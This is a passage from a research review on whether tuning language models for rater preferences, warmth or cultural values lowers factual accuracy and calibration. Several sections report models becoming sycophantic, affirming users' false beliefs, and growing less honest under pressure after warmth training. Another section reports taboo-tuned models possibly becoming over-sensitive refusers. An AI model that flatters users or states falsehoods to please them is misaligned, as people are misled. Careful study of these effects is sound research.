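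The prediction is firmer where the raters' values bear on a factual claim. Suppose a model gives 60% to the documented account of a historical event and 40% to an official version, and guidelines lead 90% of raters to prefer the official one. After training, the model gives the official version 86% with β = 1 and practically 100% with β = 0.1. The raters' preference shifts the model to the wrong answer, and the training method makes it overconfident in that answer. Raters with the opposite guidelines would make the model just as certain of the documented account, and a user would see the same confidence in both cases.

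## Whether accuracy falls because of the trait taught or because of fine-tuning itself

Researchers have also looked for losses of accuracy since the first chat assistants, and their results conflict.

### The alignment tax

In 2022 OpenAI trained its large language model GPT-3 on human feedback to make InstructGPT. Türkoğlu (2026) reviews the results in *Large Language Models*. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of an original GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. But reinforcement learning lowered the model's scores on some public language tests, an early example of an alignment tax.

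OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing pre-training updates into the reinforcement learning, so the model kept practicing predicting ordinary text while it learned to write answers that raters liked. Raters liked the new version's answers as much as the earlier version's, but some losses remained, including one in translation.

Both versions were trained on the same raters' preferences, but performance fell less in the one that also kept training on ordinary text. Much of the drop therefore seems to have come from the model losing skills that its training no longer reinforced, and less from a conflict between those skills and what the raters wanted. The experiment can't show whether another group's preferences would have caused a larger drop, because all the preferences came from one group of about 40 mostly English-speaking raters.

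Whether the same training lowered InstructGPT's accuracy depended on the test. When it summarised a text or answered questions about one, it added information that the text didn't contain 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

### Three recent results

The six tuned models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested for calibration were more accurate than their base versions on MMLU, the multiple-choice test. With the same plain prompt, they gained an average of 3.7 points, and the chat template added another 1.1. The smaller model in each family gained more. For example, Gemma 3 4B gained 7.5 points and Gemma 3 27B gained 1.4.

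Huang and colleagues report the opposite for open questions, which ask for a name or fact without offering options. Over their 22,267 questions, five tuned models scored 8 to 11 points below their base versions. After tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gained 6 points on MMLU but fell from 55.3% to 45.6% on the open questions.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested long answers in *Stick to What You Know*. They asked the versions of Olmo 3 7B that its makers published after each stage of post-training to write short biographies of 500 people. Other models then split the answers into single claims and checked each one against the person's Wikipedia page. The researchers repeated the test with a wider range of 500 topics, such as places and computing terms, and checked those answers against web searches.

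| Stage | Biography claims that were true | Number of true claims | Biographies declined | Claims on wider topics that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 30.7% | 4,638 | 9 | 77.9% |
| After DPO | 45.7% | 5,230 | 200 | 76.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51.8% | 4,860 | 229 | 78.5% |

Factual precision (the share of claims that are true) improved a great deal after SFT in the biographies but hardly changed on the wider topics. The table doesn't include a base model, so we can't tell from it whether post-training as a whole helped or hurt.

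### How much of the disagreement comes from the tests

The MMLU test is the most lenient of the three. The researchers counted the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's choice, so a model couldn't lose points by declining to answer or by wording its answer oddly. Some of the gain may come from handling the multiple-choice format better, since a base model can contain the relevant fact and still fail to pick the matching letter. That would fit the large gain of Gemma 3 4B, which started at only 49%, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

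On open questions, the prompt matters more. Huang and colleagues gave the base models two worked examples and the tuned models none, and examples can raise a score without any change to the weights. According to Türkoğlu, GPT-3's accuracy on TriviaQA, one of the two question sets in this study, was 64.3% without examples and 71.2% with them. That gain of about 7 points is close to the drop to be explained, which is 8 to 11 points. But two examples may help less than the 10 to 100 that GPT-3 usually got, so the prompts probably explain only part of the difference.

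Instructions can also make a model give fewer right answers. When the team told a tuned Llama 3 8B to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident, the model still gave only 65% of the right answers that it had previously given with high confidence. Only the prompt had changed, so the model had not lost any knowledge.

The measured drop in accuracy could also come from how answers were matched. A program took the answer from each reply, removed phrases such as "Sure, the answer is" and looked for any recorded name of the right person or thing. Human annotators confirmed that nearly all the confident errors were real, but those make up only 5% to 16% of the tuned models' wrong answers. The annotators didn't check the rest, so some may be right answers that the program marked wrong because they were worded unusually.

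More seriously, the paper's results contradict each other. An appendix gives the results for each question set separately, and there every tuned model scores 9 to 15 points higher than its base version. For Mistral-7B, the appendix figures imply that overall accuracy rose from about 36% to 48% after tuning, while the main table shows it falling from 52% to 42%. In both places the percentages match the counts of right and wrong answers, so this isn't a simple misprint. The reported fall of 8 to 11 points is therefore weak evidence that post-training damages recall.

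Another experiment in the same paper is more useful because it compares a tuned model with itself. Over ten passes of DPO on the same preference data, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the open questions fell from 47.6% after the first pass to 42.9% after the last. A modified DPO, which limits how far training can push the preferred and rejected answers apart, kept accuracy at 47.6%. Both methods used the same preferences, so the loss depended on how far training pushed the answers apart.

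The main complication for Olmo 3 is that the share of true claims leaves out the biographies the model declined to write, which were probably about people it had little information on. This could in principle explain the whole improvement from the SFT version to the DPO version. As an extreme case, if the SFT version's biographies were all equally long and all its true claims were about the 300 people the DPO version agreed to write about, then about 50% of the SFT version's claims about those people would have been true, more than the DPO version's 45.7%.

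The real SFT version surely got some things right about the other people, so declining to answer probably explains only part of the improvement. The DPO version also made more true claims in total, but its biographies were longer. On the wider topics, where even the final version declined only 29 times in 500, precision barely changed, so there is little evidence that the later stages improved factual knowledge in general.

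When a model declines requests, its lower score can also look like a loss of skill. Becker and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3 4B that scored 3 points lower than another on an instruction-following test. The entire difference came from 30 of the 541 prompts that the lower-scoring version declined, mostly requests for creative writing.

### Training on unfamiliar facts

The facts in fine-tuning examples can reduce a model's factual precision, even if the examples teach no new value or tone. Becker and colleagues tested this with Open Assistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers. They first classified each claim in the dataset's answers as known or not known to the base version of Qwen3 4B. A stronger model wrote five questions about each claim, and the base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced an answer agreeing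 with it and no more than two produced an answer contradicting it.

The team then rewrote the answers in three ways, keeping the prompts the same, and trained a separate model on each set. Each set had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals.

| Factual claims kept in the training answers | Biography claims that were true | Biographies declined (of 500) | Claims on wider topics that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
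| Only known claims | 51.8% | 214 | 84.7% |
| Half known, half unknown | 39.5% | 13 | 78.7% |
| Only unknown claims | 39.1% | 4 | 79.0% |

A plausible explanation is that a model trained to state facts it doesn't know learns to answer anyway. Since the number of refusals in training was the same, the first model must have learned something about when to decline from the known facts. Part of its higher precision comes from declining more often, as with Olmo 3. The three sets also differed in the average number of claims per answer, from 12.6 to 16.5. Even so, training on half as many unfamiliar facts did about as much harm.

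The data used to tune a model toward a culture's values may contain many facts unfamiliar to the model. A native speaker's answer about a local festival, for example, can include details that rarely appear in the mostly English text the model learned from. If training on such answers makes the model guess more, its accuracy would fall between a test before tuning and one after, and researchers might attribute the loss to the culture's values. Data from a richer or better documented country could reduce accuracy less, whatever values it contained, because the model may already know more of the facts in it.

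### Training models to be warm

Researchers have studied warmth with more careful controls than any other trait. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. The sample was spread evenly over six kinds of request, including factual questions, creative writing and advice. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They checked 50 of the rewrites, then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the full set.

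The models answered questions in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Errors rose by 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which better describes the worst combinations of model and question. The marking left out refusals, except on conspiracy theories, where a refusal counted as a right answer.

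The gap between the warm models and the originals grew when users mentioned their feelings or stated a false belief. In one test question, the user asked for the capital of France and said they thought it was London. With false beliefs like this, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When users expressed sadness, it was 11.9 points higher, even without a false belief. The researchers suggest that models learn the link between warmth and errors from human conversation, where people often soften unwelcome truths to protect a relationship.

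Several checks suggest that the warm models hadn't simply lost their knowledge. Four of the five did about as well as before on MMLU and on school maths problems, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

In the cold control, the three models were fine-tuned on terse rewrites of the same replies. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower.

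The researchers also used a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) to tell three untuned models to be warm. Accuracy tended to fall with the prompt too, though less consistently than after fine-tuning. When users stated false beliefs, the largest drops were 14 points for Qwen 2.5 32B and 12 for Llama 3.1 70B. This is the best evidence that warmth itself matters, because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights and so can't erase anything the model has learned.

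### A reply with a neutral control

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that most of the decline came from the training conversations, not from rewriting them to be warmer. They were responding to the 2025 preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which the cold control covered only two models.

They rebuilt the ShareGPT data at almost ten times the size (15,870 conversations) and made three versions. The neutral control kept ChatGPT's original replies. The warm version used the earlier study's instructions for warmth. The adaptive version was direct on factual questions, firm when the user was wrong, professional on medical or legal matters, and warm only about personal troubles.

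The team trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version. One of them, labeled DeepSeek 8B in the table, is a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from Qwen3 8B. The table shows percent accuracy on the three tests of factual knowledge that both studies used.

| Model and test | Before | Neutral | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, misconceptions | 74 | 65 | 65 | 68 |
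| Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | 66 | 64 | 60 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical exam | 59 | 57 | 56 | 61 |
| Qwen3 8B, misconceptions | 82 | 73 | 76 | 75 |
| Qwen3 8B, trivia | 54 | 49 | 45 | 49 |
| Qwen3 8B, medical exam | 66 | 63 | 62 | 61 |
| DeepSeek 8B, misconceptions | 73 | 70 | 71 | 71 |
| DeepSeek 8B, trivia | 49 | 35 | 44 | 37 |
| DeepSeek 8B, medical exam | 68 | 58 | 59 | 58 |
| Average | 65.7 | 59.3 | 59.8 | 59.9 |

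All three versions lost about 6 points on average, so the tone of the replies barely affected the total. That loss is nearly as large as the 7.4 points that Ibrahim and colleagues attribute to warmth. With small models and this kind of test, anyone who only compared scores before and after fine-tuning would have blamed warmth for a loss that training on the original replies also caused.

Individual results are less reliable than the average. Llama's and Qwen3's trivia scores each fell 4 points more after warm training than after neutral training, but 4 points is only 20 of the 500 questions. The trivia test also required an exact match, which can mark a correct but chatty answer as wrong. The paper reports untuned Llama's medical exam score as 59% in one place and 55% in another, so a difference of a few points may mean little.

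Shi and colleagues attribute the shared loss to distribution shift, meaning that the training data differed too much from the tests. ShareGPT consists of long conversations, while most of the tests use single short questions. To check this explanation, they built a second training set of 4,803 examples, in warm and adaptive versions, from datasets closer to the tests. Models trained on the warm version lost only about half a point on average over the same nine comparisons. But the second set was also less than a third as large as the first, so the smaller loss may partly reflect less training.

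With the better-matched data, training for warmth did reduce honesty on one test, MASK, which compares what a model states under pressure with what it answers when asked neutrally. In one item, the user demands a persuasive article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is more honest.

| Model | Before | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
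| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Llama's score fell by 0.23 after warm training and by 0.08 after adaptive training. In all three models, the warm version was less honest than the adaptive one. The warm models kept their scores on the factual tests, so warm training seems to have changed what they write under pressure and not what they can recall.

But this experiment had no neutral control, and the adaptive data included firm corrections of mistaken users, so part of the difference may come from firmness rather than warmth. MASK scores also change a lot under any training. With the ShareGPT data, neutral training lowered Llama's score by 0.16 and DeepSeek's by 0.26 but raised Qwen3's by 0.32, and the warm versions all scored higher than the neutral ones. The comparison between the warm and adaptive versions shows that tone can affect honesty, but not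 how much harm warmth does by itself.

The reply also contains evidence against its own main conclusion. The earlier study's warmth instructions, used without any training, lowered Llama's accuracy on misconceptions from 74% to 58% and on the medical exam from 55% to 43%, which training data can't explain. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, lost only 1 and 2 points on the same tests, and Llama's score on school maths rose from 39% to 65%. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary prompt included an instruction to focus on accuracy and the warm one didn't, but it supports the view that a trait can change answers without any loss of knowledge.

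The two studies' sycophancy results are barely comparable. Shi and colleagues asked about opinions, such as political views, while Ibrahim and colleagues used false beliefs about facts. Untuned Llama also already sided with the user 96% of the time, so warm training could hardly raise that rate.

Their test of emotional messages is more informative. They added sentences expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to factual questions. On trivia, accuracy fell by 4 points for the untuned Llama model and 5 points for the warm one, while the warm DeepSeek model lost less than the untuned one. The earlier finding that warm models are especially unreliable with emotional users therefore didn't reappear in these small models, although they were trained on the better-matched data.

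### Why the two controls disagree

The cold and neutral controls test different things. Let F be the effect on accuracy of training on these conversations at all, R the effect of having another model rewrite the replies, W the effect of warmth and C the effect of coldness. If these effects add together, the changes in accuracy are as follows.

| Training data | Change in accuracy | Example, in points |
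|---|---|---|
| Original replies | F | −6 |
| Warm rewrites | F + R + W | −7 |
| Cold rewrites | F + R + C | 0 |

In the invented example, F = −6, R = +3, W = −4 and C = +3. Comparing the warm model with the neutral control gives R + W, a loss of 1 point. Comparing it with the cold control gives W − C, a loss of 7. The true effect of warmth is a loss of 4, so the neutral control understates it and the cold control overstates it. Even with correct measurements, a group using the neutral control would conclude that warmth hardly matters, while a group using the cold control would conclude that it explains the whole loss.

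Some evidence suggests that neither R nor C is zero. Cold training made Llama 3.1 70B more accurate than the original model in some tests, so coldness may improve accuracy and hide a general loss from fine-tuning. Rewriting could also improve the training data, because a capable model may tidy up or correct ChatGPT's old replies. That could explain why DeepSeek 8B lost less accuracy on trivia after warm training than after training on the original replies. A third control, trained on replies that the same model rewrote in an ordinary tone, would change accuracy by F + R. Subtracting that from the change after warm training would leave only W.

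The studies share only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train a cold version of it. It was also the only model in their study whose MMLU score fell, which suggests that fine-tuning does more general damage to small models. The cold control covered larger models, while the neutral control covered only small ones.

Shi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily. The earlier study used its 1,617 conversations twice, while they used 15,870 once, about five times as many counting repeats. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was twice as high. Heavier training should increase the general loss, F, and so make warmth look less important. DeepSeek 8B may have been especially vulnerable because ordinary chat replies contain none of the step-by-step reasoning it relies on. Neutral training lowered its score on school maths from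 82% to 55%.

Finally, the reply tested misconceptions and medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions, while the original study let the models answer in their own words. Most of the original study's warm models also kept their scores on multiple-choice questions. A model may choose the right option from a list and still fail to correct a user in conversation, and the reply's tests could easily miss that failure.

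The two results are therefore compatible. Fine-tuning on poorly matched conversations can make small models less accurate regardless of tone, and warmth can separately make models less willing to contradict users. The evidence for the second effect is strongest where users hold false beliefs and where researchers changed only the prompt. The sizes of the two effects remain uncertain because nobody has run both controls on the same model.

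### What a study of cultural values would need

A team testing whether training on Jordanian values makes a model less accurate would need to compare that model with one trained on randomly assigned answers, as well as one trained on American values. American answers also teach a set of values, which might themselves raise or lower accuracy, so using only the American comparison would repeat the problem of the cold control. For longer replies, the same writer or rewriting model should produce every version, so that R is the same throughout.

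The versions should also contain equally familiar facts. The team could use Becker and colleagues' probing method to check which claims the starting model already knows, then balance the training sets. Otherwise a set rich in local knowledge might reduce accuracy by teaching the model to guess. The study should train each model on every version for the same amount of training, and it should include large models, since the 8-billion-parameter ones seem more fragile.

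In a further version, the team would describe the values in a system prompt and leave the weights unchanged. If accuracy falls there too, forgetting can't be the cause of that drop. If it falls only after fine-tuning, the values could still be responsible, because a prompt may convey them more weakly than training does.

The tests need both multiple-choice and open questions, with the same worked examples for every model. Graders should judge open answers by their meaning and count refusals separately. Some questions should include a false belief that the values taught might discourage the model from correcting. For instance, a user could mention that a respected grandfather takes antibiotics for the flu and ask whether that works. A model that has learned deference to elders might answer a plain question about antibiotics correctly but get this one wrong.

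The study would also need more questions than most of these experiments used. Suppose two models each answer about 70% of questions correctly and their errors are independent. With 500 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is almost 6 points, which is as large as the effect under dispute. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 4,000 questions, though usually fewer if both models answer the same ones. Researchers should also repeat the training several times, because two runs on identical data can produce models that differ by a few points.

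## What happens when a model is trained on a culture's survey answers and norms

No study has used all those controls. Several groups have trained models on a culture's survey answers or norms, but in the most direct test so far, scores on factual questions fell. The drop seems to reflect a small loss of knowledge at most, because much of the measured forgetting was a failure to answer in the required format.

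### From a survey item to an adapter

The usual method comes from Li and colleagues, who paired reworded World Values Survey questions with each culture's average answer and trained one model per culture on the pairs. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 this way cost about $6 per model.

*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows one converted item. The survey asks people how much they agree, from 1 to 10, that knowing about science isn't important in their daily life. The training record for China has three parts.

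| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Tells the model that it is a Chinese chatbot that knows China very well |
| Input | Asks whether it agrees with the statement, explains the two ends of the scale and allows only one option |
| Target output | 2 |

A target of 2 is close to complete disagreement, so training on the record teaches a model that people in China think it matters to know about science. The record contains no scientific facts, so training on it could change a model's answers to chemistry questions only as a side effect.

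Li and colleagues looked for such side effects with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They concluded that their models hadn't forgotten general skills, but neither test depends much on recalling facts.

### Ten cultures and a test of facts

Adilazuarda and colleagues added that missing test. They applied the recipe to ten cultures, training adapters for the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B with six passes over the data. They gave each adapted model the multiple-choice test MMLU, where the right answers shouldn't depend on anyone's values. They ran the experiment once with the survey data in English and once with it translated into each culture's language.

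| Adapter | Base, English data | Base, translated data | Assistant, English data | Assistant, translated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 35.05 | 35.05 | 45.38 | 45.38 |
| Arabic | 32.24 | 32.83 | 41.99 | 37.81 |
| Bengali | 48.67 | 51.81 | 45.45 | 42.77 |
| Chinese | 38.21 | 41.08 | 41.35 | 46.28 |
| English | 23.00 | 29.58 | 42.81 | 49.18 |
| German | 33.55 | 39.68 | 40.40 | 41.92 |
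| Greek | 30.75 | 31.55 | 46.05 | 36.34 |
| Korean | 27.59 | 27.57 | 41.80 | 44.63 |
| Portuguese | 46.41 | 28.77 | 40.11 | 38.08 |
| Spanish | 35.53 | 35.27 | 43.77 | 38.60 |
| Turkish | 19.74 | 18.02 | 43.93 | 40.46 |
| **Average of adapters** | **33.57** | **33.62** | **42.78** | **41.61** |

With the English data, the average fell by 1.5 points in the base model and 2.6 in the assistant. The paper's text describes the assistant as improving, but the table shows a decline.

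The individual scores are hard to explain as changes in knowledge. The Bengali adapter raised the base model's score by almost 14 points, although training on opinions from Bangladesh can't add knowledge of physics. The Turkish adapter lowered the score by 15 points, to below the level expected from random guessing. The two Portuguese adapters for the base model were trained on the same opinions in different languages, and their scores were almost 18 points apart.

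The English row is the best check on how reliable these numbers are. Translating English data into English should change nothing, but the two English adapters differ by 6.6 points in the base model and 6.4 in the assistant. Unless the team prepared the two English sets differently, scores can vary by roughly that much between two runs on the same data. That variation is more than twice the assistant's average fall. It is also larger than the 5.9-point gap between the assistant's best and worst adapters trained on English data, so there is no sign that one culture's values harm factual accuracy more than another's.

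The experiment also had no neutral control, so even a real loss could come from fine-tuning in general.

It is unclear whether the adapters learned distinct cultures. When the team tested each assistant adapter on offensive-language tasks from all ten cultures, the Spanish adapter did best on eight of the ten, although they had expected each adapter to do best on its own culture's tasks. Survey tuning raised the average score on these tasks only for the base version of Llama, not for any of the three assistants they tried. The adapters may differ more in how well they follow instructions than in the values they express.

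### Adding encyclopedia articles and social norms

The team then tried two other kinds of training data: the Wikipedia article on each culture, and NormAd, a collection of social norms with short stories that apply them. In one British story, Elena texts her friend Tom before visiting and asks when she should leave, and the model has to judge whether this is acceptable. The sets of norm examples were small, ranging from 27 for Korean culture to 239 for Arab culture.

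This time the team used three assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives MMLU scores averaged over the ten adapters.

| Training data | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 42.78 | 45.31 | 68.32 |
| Wikipedia | 26.33 | 8.23 | 58.32 |
| Norms | 19.63 | 8.07 | 65.57 |
| Survey answers and Wikipedia | 49.02 | 47.05 | 68.22 |
| Survey answers and norms | 50.43 | 55.19 | 67.51 |
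| All three | 52.61 | 64.94 | 67.33 |

Gemma's score ranges from 8 to 65 depending on the training data. These scores probably don't measure knowledge, because a few dozen stories about manners are unlikely to erase almost all of Gemma's knowledge, and adding opinions about family and religion is unlikely to prevent most of that loss.

The layout of the training records offers a better explanation. Every survey record ends with the heading "Answer" and a short reply. The MMLU test uses the same heading, and the model must reply with a letter. The Wikipedia and norm records have no such heading, only descriptions, stories and explanations. A model trained only on them would tend to answer in prose, and the team's program limited replies to just 25 tokens.

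The team's count of unreadable answers fits this explanation. After training on norms alone, Llama gave no readable letter for 72% of the questions, Gemma for 83% and Qwen for 10%. When the training data included survey answers, all three models gave a readable letter for every question. The team doesn't report a count for training on Wikipedia alone, but the similar scores suggest a similar problem.

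The program recorded every unreadable answer as "A". To see what that does to a score, one needs to know that the team reports F1, not plain accuracy. F1 is calculated for each option from two shares. Precision P is the share of the model's "A" answers that are right, and recall R is the share of questions with the right answer A that the model gets. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If Adilazuarda and colleagues averaged F1 over the four answer options, as Li and colleagues do, Gemma's score of 8% is close to what a model would get if the program read all its answers as "A". When the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, such a model has an accuracy of 25%. Its precision for A is 25% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 for A is 40%. Its F1 for each of the other three options is zero, which brings the average down to 10%.

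Unreadable answers don't quite explain the whole drop in Llama's score. By the same arithmetic, Llama would have scored about 25 after norm training, not 19.63, if it had done as well as before tuning on the 28% of questions where its answers were readable. But some of those readable answers may have been accidents, because the program accepted any capital A, B, C or D straight after the heading. A reply that began with "Because" would have counted as a B.

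Qwen's scores changed much less than those of the other two models. Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness*, also found that results depend on the model. They fine-tuned three small models on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese datasets, and dataset features associated with better cultural scores in one model often weren't associated with better scores in another. A finding about Llama 3.1 8B may therefore not hold for other models.

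### How much knowledge the survey models lost

Llama's scores were already low before any cultural tuning. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters, the assistant version scored 69.1% and the base version 62.8%. The scores were only 45.38 and 35.05 when Adilazuarda and colleagues had the models write their answers. The difference for the assistant is almost 24 points, about nine times the average fall after survey tuning. None of this difference comes from training on a culture's values, but some may come from using F1, from the prompt or from the compressed 4-bit form in which the team ran the models.

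Results from the mixed datasets support the same interpretation. After training on all three kinds of data, the assistant scored 52.61, 7 points more than before. Cultural articles, norms and opinions are unlikely to have taught it that much about law or biology, so the training probably helped it show knowledge it already had.

Unreadable answers can't explain the small fall after survey tuning, however, because the assistant gave none on MMLU before or after. The models may have changed how they choose a letter. Always picking one letter scores 10 and guessing at random scores 25, so a model that keeps choosing the same one or two letters might score 18 to 20, as the Turkish base adapter did. Survey training could encourage this habit, because its targets are short answers in a fixed format.

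Reading the tuned models' answer probabilities would help to settle this, and an appendix to the paper is meant to do so. For the assistant, though, 19 of the appendix's 20 figures are identical to those from written answers, so it isn't an independent check. The base model's figures do differ. Its Bengali adapter scored highest on written answers (48.67) but lowest by probability (22.53), so its apparent gain was probably not a gain in knowledge. But the base model's adapters average only 29 by probability, less than half of what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got from the untuned model, so this test seems to have problems too.

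On this evidence, the collapse after training on norms or Wikipedia alone was mostly a failure to answer in the required form. The fall of 1.5 to 2.6 points after survey tuning could be a small loss of knowledge, a change in which answer letters the model tends to pick, or chance, and the experiment is too noisy to distinguish between them.

### Changing one value at a time

A larger survey experiment gives a better estimate of the harm. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) wrote 594 statements expressing the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition and achievement. They asked each model to rate the statements from 1 to 6. To weaken one value, they changed the ratings of its statements to 1 and kept the model's other ratings. They then trained an adapter on the resulting ratings, using about 16,000 examples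 made by putting the statements into different question templates.

The training lowered ratings of new statements about the target value by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points on the six-point scale, while ratings for other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6. General ability changed far less than the expressed values did. In the next table, the scores after tuning are averages over ten adapters, one for each weakened value.

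| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 68.10 | 65.85 | 80.44 | 80.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.44 | 67.12 | 77.79 | 75.75 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.98 | 71.56 | 88.55 | 87.22 |

All six averages fell, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but the losses on MMLU were only 1.3 to 2.3 points. Llama lost half as much as in the ten-culture experiment, even though it was trained on far more examples. On the maths problems, the graders accepted any reply with the right final number, so a change of format would not be mistaken for a loss of skill.

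These were not national values. An average over ten adapters can also hide a larger loss in one of them. Nie and colleagues can't say how much of the loss came from changing the values, because they compared the adapters' MMLU scores only with those of the untuned models. They had also trained a neutral control, an adapter that learned the same questions with all the original ratings. If that control also lost one or two points, changing the values didn't lower the scores.

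The study shows that a model's expressed values can change a lot while it keeps nearly all the knowledge that MMLU tests. But values such as security and tradition don't bear on the MMLU questions, so the effect might be larger on factual questions that touch on the value taught.

### Training on taboos

He et al. came closer to such questions, because whether something is taboo in a given country is a fact about its culture. They collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. For example, a green hat makes a bad gift in China, where it suggests that a man's wife is unfaithful, but it has good associations in Saudi Arabia.

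The team tested models' knowledge of taboos with yes-or-no questions, such as whether one can give a green hat to a Chinese man. They tested behaviour with trap questions that hide the taboo in an ordinary request, such as asking for help choosing a stylish green hat for a Chinese friend. Models often answered the yes-or-no question correctly but ignored the same taboo in the trap question. In English, this happened with 63% of the taboos for Qwen3 8B and 68% for GPT-4o-mini.

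To correct this, the researchers used example answers to train Qwen3 8B to respond to trap questions by declining the request, explaining the taboo and suggesting an alternative. The share of unsafe replies to trap questions fell from 67.5% to 22.0%, but accuracy on the yes-or-no questions also fell, from 75.6% to 69.0%.

According to He and colleagues, the model is less accurate because it is over-sensitive, meaning that it reacts to alarming words and ignores the context. That doesn't fit the green hat question, where an overcautious model would answer "no" and be right. The model may instead have learned to open with an apology and a refusal. The scoring program looked for a match with the expected "yes" or "no", so it could have marked a refusal as wrong even when the explanation after it was correct. The researchers don't report refusals separately, so either explanation could be right.

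They then mixed in other data, for a training set of 658 trap questions, 2,432 survey items and 24 yes-or-no questions about taboos. Accuracy in English rose to 78.1%, slightly above the starting point, while the share of unsafe replies stayed low at 23.3%. Accuracy also rose in Chinese, from 72.2% to 75.4%, and barely changed in Spanish.

He and colleagues credit the survey answers with restoring the balance. But they had added the 24 yes-or-no questions so that the model could still answer in that form, and those questions may account for much of the recovery. Testing a version with the 24 questions and no survey data would separate their effects. In this study, as in the ten-culture one, the largest loss followed training on a single kind of text, and mixing in short question-and-answer examples removed it.

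### A narrower range of answers

Survey tuning has a clearer effect on how varied a model's opinions are. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then told each model to answer as particular respondents, giving details such as country, age, sex and education, and compared its answers with the respondents' own.

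The tuned models matched real respondents better, by 1.7 to 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, but they also began to give nearly the same answer for everyone. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity as the average difference between the answers given for people from different countries. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before tuning and between 0.5 and 10.6 after it, while real respondents scored 37.9. On average, a model used two or three different options per question before tuning and between one and two after it, compared with 3.6 for people.

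The tuned models sometimes agreed on an answer that wasn't the most popular one among the real respondents. On one question, 54% of the respondents said they somewhat trusted people of another nationality, but nearly all of the tuned models answered "Do not trust very much" every time.

One-sided training examples can't fully explain this narrowing. *CultureLLM* used a single answer per culture, but Zhang and colleagues trained on the answers of 20 individuals from each country, chosen for variety, and the models still converged.

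The way a model picks its answers may explain part of the result. If it gives one option a 60% probability and another 40%, and always picks the likelier one, it will give the same answer every time even though its probabilities are split. The diversity score counts the options chosen, so it doesn't measure how certain the models became.

Training can also improve average alignment while reducing it for some groups. For one Nigerian persona, alignment fell in every model family, dropping from 51.5 to 37.6 in the Qwen models. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) found a similar shift in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* when they compared full distributions of answers. They trained the Polish model Bielik 11B on fewer than 1,200 examples for the five demographic groups it matched worst. The mismatch fell by 16.8%, but the worst-matched groups changed from elderly Americans to elderly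 Chinese people.

These results concern opinions, so they don't show that a tuned model gets more facts wrong. But they matter for factual questions about what a population believes. Someone using one of these models to estimate how Nigerians or Americans feel about foreigners would see agreement where the survey found wide differences.

### No before-and-after test of calibration

No published study appears to have measured expected calibration error (ECE) before and after tuning a model to a culture's values. The MMLU experiments above report only accuracy, so they can't show a change in calibration.

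Released models are poorly calibrated on local facts even without cultural tuning. *MSQA* (2026) tests models on short factual questions from many languages and cultures and asks them to state their confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.34 for GPT-5.2, the best result, 0.39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.68 for Qwen3-Next. Most of the models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. Training that taught a model these local facts could improve its calibration by making more of its confident answers right. Survey answers contain few such facts, so training on them is less likely to help.

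Research on ordinary fine-tuning doesn't firmly predict how cultural tuning will affect calibration either. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares several ways of scoring a model's confidence before and after supervised fine-tuning. It rates each score by how well it separates good answers from bad ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On a reading test, the rating for average token probability rose from 0.06 to 0.35 with full training. For the same models on the same test, another score's rating fell from 0.09 to −0.24, which means it tended to give bad answers higher confidence than good ones. Whether cultural tuning appears to help or harm calibration could therefore depend on which confidence score researchers use.

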